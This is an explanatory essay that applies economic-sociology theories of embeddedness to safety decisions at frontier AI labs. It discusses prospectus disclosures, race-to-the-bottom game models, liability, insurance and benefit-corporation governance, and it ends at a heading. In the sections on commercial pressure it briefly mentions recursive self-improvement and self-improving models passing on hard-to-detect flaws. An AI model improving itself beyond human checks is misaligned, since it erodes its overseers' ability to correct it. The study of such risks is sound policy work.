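# How commerce, government and social norms shape safety decisions at frontier AI companies

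## What does it mean to say that a lab's safety decisions are embedded in society?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Such companies constantly make safety decisions, which are choices about testing, safeguards, security, access, permitted uses, or the timing of training and release that aim to limit harm. Economic sociology, the study of markets as social and political arrangements, has a word for the way other people and institutions enter into choices like these. The word is embeddedness: the dependence of economic decisions on social ties, institutions, shared beliefs and political power. (It has no connection with "embedded evaluators", outside safety assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's.)

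Take an invented but ordinary case. A lab has trained a model that writes software very well, and its testers find that the model can also break into poorly defended computer networks. The lab can sell the model at once, sell it with some requests blocked, offer it only to organisations it has checked, or spend two more months on tests. A good many people can affect that choice:

- rivals, who may bring out a similar model first;
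- investors, who paid for the training and expect revenue from it;
- cloud suppliers, who own the data centres and may also hold shares in the lab;
- customers, some of whom want the new capability now, while others will not buy a model they think unsafe;
- officials, who can demand tests, restrict sales, or become customers themselves;
- staff, who can object, resign or talk to the press;
- outside researchers, who can find a flaw and publish it.

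### What labs decide, and who decides it

Testing usually comes first. A lab chooses which dangers its testers look for, how long they get, and whether outsiders may test as well. For safeguards, the lab can train the model to refuse certain requests and run filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Security means protecting the lab's systems, above all the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough compute can run the model without the lab's filters.

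Access concerns who may use the model. A lab may limit it to its own staff, a few vetted organisations or paying customers, or it may publish the weights ("open weights") so that anyone can download them. Permitted uses are the terms that come with access. A lab might sell to a government agency but forbid mass surveillance. Timing covers when to begin a training run, when to pause it and when to release the model. Compute is the processing capacity, chiefly AI chips in data centres, that labs use to train and run models. Labs pay for compute even when it sits idle, so a pause costs them money from the first day. The categories overlap in practice. A lab that cannot finish its tests by the planned date, for example, may release on time to fewer people.

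Labs differ in how they divide the work, but generally research teams run the tests and write up the results, security engineers guard the model weights, lawyers and policy staff draft the rules on use, and product managers want a release date. For a major release, the chief executive and a few senior colleagues usually decide, on advice from a safety committee or a designated executive, and the board can question or replace them. Smaller choices, such as how strict a filter should be, seldom reach senior leaders.

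### Polanyi and Granovetter

The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the idea of embeddedness its best-known form. In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) wanted to explain why a century of relative peace among the European powers ended in world war and economic collapse. He blamed an attempt, begun in industrialising England, to run society through self-regulating markets. In his account, people before the nineteenth century had always kept the economy subordinate to politics, religion and social relations, and the classical economists wanted to reverse that order. He called their self-adjusting market a "stark Utopia" because, he argued, it could not last long without destroying people and their natural surroundings. It required treating labour, land and money, which he called fictitious commodities, as if someone had produced them for sale. People resisted, and their protective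 measures disrupted the market and did damage of another kind. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the resistance to it the double movement.

Fred Block, the sociologist who wrote the introduction to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, takes Polanyi to mean that governments and economists tried to free the market from society and could not. Readers, including the historian Fernand Braudel, have often taken him to mean that markets did break free in the nineteenth century, which Block considers a misreading. Block compares the attempt to stretching a giant elastic band. The tension rises until the band snaps, which stands for social disintegration, or until the economy returns to a more embedded position.

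A safety decision would be fully disembedded if prices alone determined it. The lab would do as much testing as buyers paid for and no more. If Polanyi is right, an industry that tries to work this way will meet resistance from the people it endangers and end up under new constraints. But his argument is about whole societies over decades, so it does little to explain why one lab delays a model in a given month while another releases one.

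Mark Granovetter, an American sociologist, worked at a scale closer to that question and doubted Polanyi's account of history. Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, held that economic life in earlier societies was less embedded than Polanyi's followers claimed, that modernisation had changed this less than they believed, and that economists had underrated social ties in earlier and modern societies alike. He mainly criticised two pictures of how people make decisions. In the "undersocialised" picture, common in economics, people calculate their own advantage and social ties at most get in the way. In the "oversocialised" picture, a term he adapted from the sociologist Dennis Wrong, people have absorbed their group's norms so thoroughly that following them feels like no burden.

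Granovetter observed that both pictures isolate the decision-maker. In one she considers only her own interests, and in the other she follows only the rules she learned long ago, so in both, her current relationships make no difference. He argued instead that people pursue their purposes within "concrete, ongoing systems of social relations". For example, they might trust a supplier because the last contract went well, or avoid cheating a firm because they will meet its managers again.

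Embeddedness is compatible with self-interest. Granovetter kept rational action as a working hypothesis, as long as the things people want include approval, status and power. He mentions managers who dodge audits and fight over the prices that one division charges another. This costs their firm money but makes sense given their position and ambitions within it. Similarly, a lab researcher who annoys her superiors by holding out for another week of tests may be protecting her standing among people whose judgement she values. The fact that someone benefited from a safety decision is therefore not evidence against embeddedness.

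He also remarked that where one firm clearly dominates another, the weaker firm tends to give way early, sometimes without any open confrontation, so public quarrels are only a small part of the actual conflicts. A lab that depends on a single cloud supplier, for example, might adjust its plans to that supplier's wishes and leave no trace of a dispute, so outsiders who see no quarrel cannot conclude that the supplier had no influence.

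Granovetter said his analysis dealt with proximate causes and left open why an economy has the networks it has. The two versions of embeddedness can therefore work together, as Grabher's *Enclosure 4.0* (2021) shows using a study by Alex Wood and colleagues. The study looked at remote workers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa who do jobs from data entry to programming through digital platforms. The platforms had detached this work from the norms and legal protections that usually surround employment, which is disembedding in Polanyi's sense. The workers meanwhile built networks among themselves for practical help and moral support, which is embeddedness in Granovetter's sense. The networks explain how the work gets done, while the institutions explain the conditions under which people do it. To understand a lab's decision, one would look at personal and business ties to see how it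 came about, and at law, politics and common beliefs to see what the people making it thought was possible.

### Four kinds of embeddedness, and the idea of a field

In 1990 the sociologists Sharon Zukin and Paul DiMaggio divided embeddedness into four kinds, each of which has a counterpart at AI labs. *Cognitive and Cultural Embeddedness* (Dequech, 2003) quotes their definitions.

Cognitive embeddedness refers to the habits of mind that limit economic reasoning. No lab can examine every way a new model might cause harm, so many work from a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. This narrows the question to whether the model has reached one of those levels, and a danger for which no level has been defined may get less attention.

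Cultural embeddedness is the way shared understandings shape a firm's strategies and goals. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released smaller versions first and published the full one in November. Many machine learning researchers objected. They were used to publishing what they built, so a lab was expected to justify withholding a model but not releasing one.

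Structural embeddedness, the kind Granovetter described, means that economic exchange takes place within continuing personal relations. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so senior people at the two competing labs had been colleagues and could judge whether to believe each other's assurances.

Political embeddedness means that struggles for power among companies and bodies such as legislatures and courts shape economic decisions. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety protocols. AI companies lobbied over its terms, and the governor vetoed it. Whether the law required a given precaution or left it to the lab depended on that political contest.

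These kinds of embeddedness can overlap. Dequech argues that people acquire many of their habits of mind from others, which makes cognitive and cultural embeddedness hard to separate. He also distinguishes between how institutions restrain people, inform them about what others will probably do, and influence what they want. Most economists, he says, focus mainly on the restraint. A lab's safety framework might do all three by blocking a release, helping rivals predict how the lab will act, and leading new staff to care about passing its tests.

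Firms learn from one another within what sociologists call a field, a set of organisations that watch one another and share an understanding of rank, rules and acceptable conduct. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu applied the word to domains such as law, art and religion, each with its own hierarchy, values and struggles. The frontier labs fit the description fairly well. They compare their models on the same benchmarks, hire from one another and read one another's safety documents. A lab can lose standing by falling behind on capability or by doing something the others regard as reckless. The concept implies that being thought reckless will matter less to a company that trains powerful models but does not care what the other labs think of it.

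### Has the word come to cover everything?

At a conference in 2002, Granovetter said he now rarely used the term "embeddedness". He called it "almost meaningless" because other writers had stretched it to mean almost anything (Krippner, Granovetter and colleagues, 2004, *Polanyi Symposium*). Williams (2023), in *An Economic Sociology of Law Reimagined*, finds the same fault in responses to the 2008 financial crash, in which people described the economy as embedded in society, society in the economy, and law in both.

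Greta Krippner raised a different objection at the conference, arguing that sociologists who say social ties surround the market have left the market itself unexamined, as if it had a bare exchange with no history at its centre. In her view, even an instantaneous purchase depends on states, culture and past conflicts over who may sell what. Block accepted much of this. He answered that the concept of embeddedness needed to be richer, since all markets rest on legal rules and moral understandings, and even impersonal ones collapse quickly if people stop following the rules.

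However, the more the concept covers, the less it can explain. If every market is always embedded, embeddedness cannot explain why two markets differ. Williams discusses this as the problem of "how much". Block once proposed a scale from high to low "marketness", and Krippner replied that such a scale lets social factors in only as one moves away from the market end. Granovetter refused to measure embeddedness at all. He had come to treat the word as an umbrella term, a prompt to look for connections between economic activity and everything it is mixed up with.

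The general idea of embeddedness can prompt good questions about an AI lab, but it is too broad to be tested. To explain a decision by embeddedness, we have to name what the decision depends on and say what would happen if that were different. Granovetter did this in a 1985 paper. The economist Oliver Williamson had argued that firms bring complex dealings in-house because a hierarchy restrains cheating. Granovetter predicted instead that firms would face strong pressure to merge where they had no personal network between them, or one full of conflict, and no such pressure where a stable network already set standards of behaviour. Researchers could use data on mergers and personal ties to test which of them was right.

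Nicole Biggart and Tom Beamish gave an example, which Biggart presented at the same conference. A Californian energy institute wanted to know why developers of commercial buildings ignored off-the-shelf energy-saving technology. Economists had told the institute that builders would care once energy became expensive enough, but that did not seem to hold through business cycles. Anthropologists had blamed the culture of architects, who supposedly valued looks over function. The institute's funders then paid to teach architects about the technology, but the architects already knew all about it and still did not install it.

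Biggart and Beamish interviewed people across the trade and found that developers, bankers and appraisers thought of a building as an investment that had to yield a steady income for decades without surprises. A novel heating system meant an unfamiliar contractor and an uncertain future cost. Krippner and colleagues report Biggart's additional comment that the technology did appear in government buildings, corporate headquarters that served as emblems of the company, and other buildings whose owners meant to occupy them. The same equipment was on sale to everyone, but the relations around each kind of building differed.

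The case is persuasive, but an economist could argue that self-interest accounts for part of the contrast. An owner who occupies an energy-efficient building saves on the energy bill, while an investor who leases it out may not. Biggart said that an investor who tried to sell such a building would never get the money back. Comparisons between labs have the same problem, so they are informative only where the commercial incentives are close to equal.

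### Tests, and two rival explanations

We can test whether safety decisions are embedded in society by comparing labs or by following one lab over time. If they are embedded, similar labs under similar competition should decide differently when their ties, governments or norms differ. A single lab's decisions should also change when its ties, its government's demands or the norms around it change, even if its rivals and finances stay much the same. Biggart's advice to her funders relied on this second prediction. She told them that the market would not solve the problem, and suggested either setting legal standards for buildings or campaigning to make pension funds ashamed of inefficient buildings.

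One alternative is a pure competition model, in which a lab does whatever best protects its market position and pays for safety only where customers want it or where an accident would cost more than preventing one. If so, labs in the same position should make the same decisions, whoever runs them and wherever they are. They should become less cautious when a rival catches up and more cautious when their lead grows. The model is simple and appealing in an industry this expensive, but it often assumes that firms which choose badly will disappear, an assumption Granovetter attacked in Williamson's work. This holds only if market selection is strong and somebody has the means to carry out the better choice. There are only a handful of labs, and some are part of very large companies, so a lab could misjudge its commercial interest for years and survive.

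The other alternative explains safety decisions by the personal values of a lab's leaders. On this view, whether a lab is careful depends on whether its chief executive worries about catastrophe. Its decisions should then hold steady when outside pressure shifts and change when the leadership changes. This account overlaps with embeddedness, since leaders got their values somewhere, quite possibly from the same circle of researchers. The two accounts differ on whether present relations still matter once the values are in place. If those relations no longer matter, the leader resembles the oversocialised person of Granovetter's critique, who carries all social influence inside her head.

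| What happens | Pure competition | Leaders' values | Embeddedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs compete on equal terms but have different ties, governments or norms | They decide alike | They differ only if their leaders do | They differ, in line with those ties, governments or norms |
| A rival releases a stronger model | Labs hurry or relax their safeguards | Little changes | The response varies with each lab's ties and obligations |
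| A lab gets a new chief executive and nothing else changes | Little changes | Decisions change | Little changes, unless the newcomer brings new ties |
| Officials, staff or other labs change what they expect; leader and rivals stay the same | Little changes, unless money is at stake | Little changes | Decisions change |

Real cases will rarely be this simple. There are few frontier labs, they differ in many ways at once, and a new government, a new investor and a new rival can all arrive in the same quarter. It is especially hard to tell why labs agree. Labs that face the same competition may reach the same policy separately, but organisations in one field also tend to become alike by copying or obeying one another (sociologists call this isomorphism), and only the sequence of events can distinguish the two explanations. Published policies are weaker evidence than conduct, because a firm's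 practice can come to differ from its formal rules, which is known as decoupling.

When a lab changes a safety decision because of financial pressure from government, the change counts as evidence of political embeddedness, with commerce as the channel. Suppose officials threaten to cancel a lab's contracts unless it drops a restriction on use, and the lab drops it. The threat came from a political decision, and a lab with the same rivals but a different government would not have faced it. The case therefore supports political embeddedness even though a defender of the competition model could say that the lab merely protected its revenue. It does not support any claim about norms.

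## How does commercial pressure reach a safety decision?

Competition affects a lab's safety decisions mainly through time and money. When a rival releases a stronger model, each extra week of testing becomes riskier for the lab's business, because customers may leave and investors may lose patience. A lab that uses its newest model in its own research has another reason to finish it quickly. Other commercial incentives favour caution, because customers, courts and insurers can make a careless release expensive.

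Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before its shares began trading publicly on 19 November. In it, Anthropic warned investors that safety work "could slow our capability gains" and let less cautious rivals move ahead (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*).

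Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect the company. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that such disclosures limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if a disaster happens. A statement that safety measures "could" have an effect is therefore weak evidence that they have had it. The revenue and customer figures are stronger evidence, because investors can sue if they are false. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects a bias in the other direction, that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal company.

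OpenAI also filed for a share sale, but confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not go public this year. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, while Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI tools. Anthropic is therefore probably more exposed to competition in AI than Google or Meta, and its figures do not represent the whole industry.

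### When a rival releases a stronger model

In early December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 became popular with users, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*, he told staff to prioritize improving ChatGPT, and OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse. Teams joined daily calls, and managers encouraged employees to change roles temporarily. A rival's release can evidently redirect a lab's staff within weeks. However, the paused projects were commercial, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI tested less.

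When a rival's model alarms managers, they want a competing model and set an early release date for it. If training overruns, the testers start late, and someone has to choose between delaying the release and shortening the tests. A lab with another release planned soon afterwards has less room to delay. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, Reuters, 2026) quotes the draft prospectus as calling a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier.

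On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Ten days later the company released Claude Opus 5.5, which was meant to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Reuters reporting cited in Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Anthropic said its appeal applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected labs to be able to train soon, and not to current ones. The distinction may well be sincere, but it exempts the releases that bring in revenue now.

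### Customers, investors and the newest model

In 2025, customers who pay for what they use supplied about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in revenue, and subscriptions supplied most of the rest (Reuters in Business Standard, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). Customers who pay this way can move some of their work to another lab without cancelling anything. Two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of that year's revenue (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, but the five largest together still supplied about a quarter (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*).

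Developers already move work between AI models. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, Hürriyet Daily News reports, which suggests that developers moved their cheaper tasks and kept paying Anthropic for harder ones. So far, Anthropic has lost less business than the threat of customers leaving would suggest. For every $100 that a group of customers had spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September 2026, even after accounting for those who cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

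Falling prices give a lab another reason to keep releasing models. The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. A lab that stopped improving its models would have to sell them for less and less. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models under six months old. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed in the lead for long.

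The lab in the earlier example was considering two more months of tests. How much money the delay would cost depends largely on what other labs do. For a rough estimate, suppose the model will earn well for six months after the planned release date, until a rival releases something better. If the rival's date is fixed, the lab loses a third of the model's best earning period by waiting. If the rival also waits two months, the lab still gets its six months, only later.

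Investors add to the pressure when they have paid for growth that has not happened yet. Anthropic's owners hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion, based on a forecast of $190 to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, Dagens PS reports. Revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But it had grown 145% the quarter before, and investors lowered their expected valuation to around $1.3 trillion. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though he mentions claims that demand is also seasonal.

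Commercial pressure can shorten a safety test even if no investor asks for a shorter one. Granovetter observed that firms often give way to a stronger firm they depend on before there is any open disagreement. Managers who know what a poor quarter does to the valuation can similarly adjust the schedule themselves. Their companies also have to meet financial commitments whether or not a release is late. Anthropic, for example, had committed about $895 billion by the end of September, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

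Investors' view of safety itself is less clear. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for a slowdown, and some people speculated that the banks arranging Anthropic's share sale would lower the price or postpone the sale. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might value the company less because its legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit. Brad Gerstner, whose firm co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, responded to the worries in September by saying that "the market knows how to price risk". On the first day of trading, the shares opened 34% above the offer price of $83. The risk section clearly did not scare off buyers, although nobody knows what they would have paid for a less cautious Anthropic.

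Safety work and product development also draw on the same resources. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described safety efforts as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. Cash may be the least of these limits, since Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Compute is harder to get at short notice, so cash does little to help when a safety team and a product team want the same chips this month.

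### Using the new model to build the next one

A lab can put a new model to work on its own research before anyone outside has access. Anthropic reported in its S-1 that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A better model therefore helps the lab build the next one sooner. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which models develop better models with little or no human help. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

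Commercial pressure affects some safety decisions more than others. If a lab delays a public release but lets its researchers use the model, it loses sales, but the model still speeds up its research. Delaying training, or restricting what its own staff may do with the model, slows the research too, which delays every later model. Competitive pressure is therefore strongest on decisions about training and internal use, which outsiders rarely see.

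Faster research also leaves less time for tests. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that self-improving models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". The company's answer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, is that making AI safe requires more powerful AI. If models speed up safety research as much as everything else, the lab might keep pace with the danger. But a lab that wanted to move fast for commercial reasons would make the same argument, so to judge it, outsiders would need to see how much of the extra research capacity goes to safety.

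### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of competition, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

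A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning safely. A team with enmity 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its safety level to slightly below the leader's level minus the gap in their capabilities. Its chance of success then equals that reduced safety level. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, in which case the runner-up gets 1 − e.

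Overtaking the leader lowers the runner-up's chance of success by an amount equal to the lead. It also spares the runner-up a rival's win, a benefit of s × e, where s is the leader's safety and e is enmity. The runner-up gains from overtaking only if s × e is greater than the lead. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as the lead divided by enmity without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and if that figure exceeds 1, it can take every precaution. This makes the leader's safety min(1, lead / enmity).

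With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the runner-up faces these choices:

| Leader's safety | Runner-up's payoff if it stays behind | Runner-up's payoff if it overtakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | It overtakes |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | It overtakes |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | It gains nothing by overtaking |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | It stays behind |

The leader settles on a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 0.6. The teams might reach this point gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the other. If enmity is halved to 0.25, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 0.2. Doubling the lead has the same effect.

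Adding teams usually increases the danger, since the two most capable are then likely to be closer together. More surprisingly, making every team's capability public usually increases it too. Armstrong and colleagues also modeled teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. If capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, two such teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. Once everyone's capability is public, the average chance of disaster rises from 0.5 to 0.67 with two teams and from 0.8 to 0.83 with five. Frontier labs are closer to the public case because they publish benchmark results for each new model. But they may not know how hard the remaining problems are, so they may still be partly ignorant of their own capability.

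Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, and they leave out customers who might refuse an unsafe product. So far, however, several AI labs have earned money at once, and the lead has changed hands. The single-winner assumption would become more realistic if recursive self-improvement gave one lab a lasting advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out that giving every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster means the disaster harms all of them equally. That assumption fits the end of civilisation better than a data leak, which mostly harms the lab responsible and its customers.

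Later models drop or vary some of these assumptions. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines how the behaviour of two states with different technical knowledge changes with enmity and with the performance they must give up for safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from investment theory, in which a costly mistake is normally a reason to wait. It concludes that the fear of coming second can remove the value of waiting. Players then race as if there were no risk, however large the shared catastrophe, because a lab that holds back still suffers if its rival has the accident. This is more pessimistic than the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a big enough lead lets a team take full safety precautions.

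### Where enmity and safety floors come from

In the 2013 model, enmity is a single number, the same for every pair of teams, and a team can set its safety to zero. An economic sociologist would ask what determines the level of enmity and what limits how far a team can cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues recognized part of this, and suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

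Ownership affects enmity. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its compute and compete with it directly, and they sold 47% of its 2025 output. When Anthropic wins a customer from Google, Google gets some of the money back through its shares and cloud contracts, so it should mind the loss less than OpenAI would. However, Business Standard reports that the cloud companies also learn about Anthropic's pricing, and in the race model, better information about a rival can make the race more dangerous.

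Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI. Those personal ties might make agreement between the two labs easier, but they have also left a rivalry between the chief executives. When Altman said in September that it was "an ill-advised moment to go public", Hindustan Times took the remark as a dig at Amodei, his "arch-rival". Rivalry can also be political. Amodei wrote the same month that not building AI might place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Someone who believes this will feel much more enmity towards a Chinese state laboratory than towards Google, and will accept more risk to stay ahead of it.

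Armstrong and colleagues did not include a legal minimum for safety in their model. This omission is just as important, but it is easy to fix. If the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, but a law requires everyone to have a safety level of at least 0.5, the runner-up can no longer overtake a leader whose safety is below 0.7 without breaking the law. The leader can therefore raise its safety from 0.4 to as much as 0.7, well above the legal minimum.

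If the minimum of 0.5 applies only to the leader, the result is worse than with no rule. The runner-up gets a payoff of 0.25 by staying behind, but 0.3 by setting its own safety just under 0.3 and overtaking. It therefore overtakes, and the chance of disaster rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The same logic is behind an Anthropic executive's remark when the company dropped its pledge to pause. The executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

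But the argument depends on the numbers. With enmity at 0.25, the leader would choose 0.8 anyway, so the pledge would not put it at a disadvantage. A lab that cites competition as a reason to relax its safeguards is therefore making claims about the size of its lead and its rivals' intentions, which people can check or dispute. The lab might also be able to change those intentions, for instance by offering to accept a rule that binds everyone.

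### Does competition reduce spending on safety?

In the race model, competition can lower safety under certain assumptions. Very little research has measured whether it has done so at AI labs. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, a review by a large international group of experts, found no direct studies of the question for AI. To study it, a researcher would need to know what several labs spent on safety over several years and how much pressure they faced from rivals at the time.

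Labs publish almost nothing about how commercial pressure affects their safety decisions. Anthropic did not disclose its safety spending in its draft prospectus. Earlier in September, it had said that safety work used about 6% of its research compute, measured over a single week in July, according to Wang and Soni. One week at one lab cannot show a trend. The figure also depends on which projects the lab counts as safety work, and it leaves out staff. A lab could also double its safety budget and still cut the time for testing before a release, so spending figures alone might not show the main effect of commercial pressure.

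Research on other industries supports the concern. Victor Bennett and colleagues found that vehicle emissions testing stations in New York State were more lenient when they had more local competitors, since a driver whose car failed could go elsewhere next time. But those drivers wanted lenient tests, while a company that buys an AI model may want thorough testing because it will suffer from some of the model's faults itself.

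Some of the labs' own decisions go against the pure competition model's prediction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft. OpenAI was competing hard at the time. But the theft of Anthropic's weights would also have been a commercial disaster, so the delay could also fit the pure competition model. OpenAI's decision in September to hold back a new model after poor results in safety tests is harder to explain by competition alone, unless a flawed release would have hurt its business more than the delay.

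The revenue figures show how a delay could hurt a lab financially, so it is reasonable for now to believe that competition makes caution more expensive. The figures do not show how often labs respond by testing less.

### Customers, courts and insurers

Amodei has long argued that safety is good for business. He told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic said in the draft prospectus that "the market will reward" building reliable and secure AI. The company benefits if people believe this, but the mechanism is plausible, since a bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts will pay more for one that follows instructions.

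Customer demand should improve reliability more than protection for third parties, because customers notice only some of the harms that matter. A bank will notice if its AI agent sends money to the wrong account. It has much less reason to pay for filters that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital's network, and it may find them a nuisance if they also block legitimate work. Some precautions serve both purposes, such as training a model to stay within the permissions its user has given it.

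A model's failures after release can also hurt the lab. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects misbehaving models to cost investors money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. Trevor Noren, of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate issue was whether labs whose models misbehave can keep growing. Investors with these concerns see safety as necessary for growth. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". A lab that takes this possibility seriously has more financial reason to spend two months on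 tests before release.

A lab can also lose customers by being careful. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. A reputation for firmness can attract some buyers and deter others, depending on who they are and whom they answer to.

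Legal liability should make a lab take account of harm to people who are not its customers, because if courts make it pay for the damage its models do, precautions save it money even when no buyer asks for them. The disclosures in the S-1 limit investors' claims of securities fraud, but a person injured by a product can still sue, so this incentive remains. It weakens for the largest disasters, since a company cannot pay out more than it has. For a lab with $200 billion in assets, damage of $300 billion and damage of $3 trillion both mean bankruptcy, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one. A lab may also doubt that a court could trace a particular cyberattack to its model.

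Insurers sometimes push companies to be careful when courts do not. They study a risk before they cover it, charge careful clients less and refuse clients who skip basic precautions, so carelessness costs a company money before anything goes wrong. Anthropic told investors that this might not work for AI, because insurers have no history of writing such policies and a catastrophe might exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate." Insurers could still cover smaller harms, such as a faulty AI agent damaging a client's systems, and demand better tests in return. The lab would bear the losses from a catastrophe up to the value of its assets, and the public would bear the rest.

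## Can a lab's charter and ownership protect safety decisions from investors?

Some precautions never pay for themselves, because no customer, court or insurer rewards them. A lab can still take them if the people with power over the company accept the cost. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and may replace those who keep giving up profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed these rules to give investors less control over the board. The changes limit shareholders' power fairly well, but they do much less to limit the power of employees and suppliers, who forced OpenAI's board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman in 2023 despite having no votes.

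### What a public benefit corporation obliges directors to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial arm has been one since 2025. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

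Directors deciding on the two extra months of testing in the earlier example may vote for the delay because it protects strangers. Shareholders who lose money as a result will find it hard to sue, because Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

The same rule protects directors who vote to release the model at once. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that people the company might harm cannot sue over how the directors struck the balance. Shareholders can sue, but they usually gain from an early release. Lawsuits over a company's public purpose have been rare. Some legal scholars consider the form nearly redundant, since directors of ordinary companies can also consider the public and rely on the same rule.

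The duty therefore works mostly as a permission, and whether directors use it depends on who appoints them. Owners can also give up benefit corporation status. Elon Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, and it had dropped that status by May 2024.

### Who controls Anthropic

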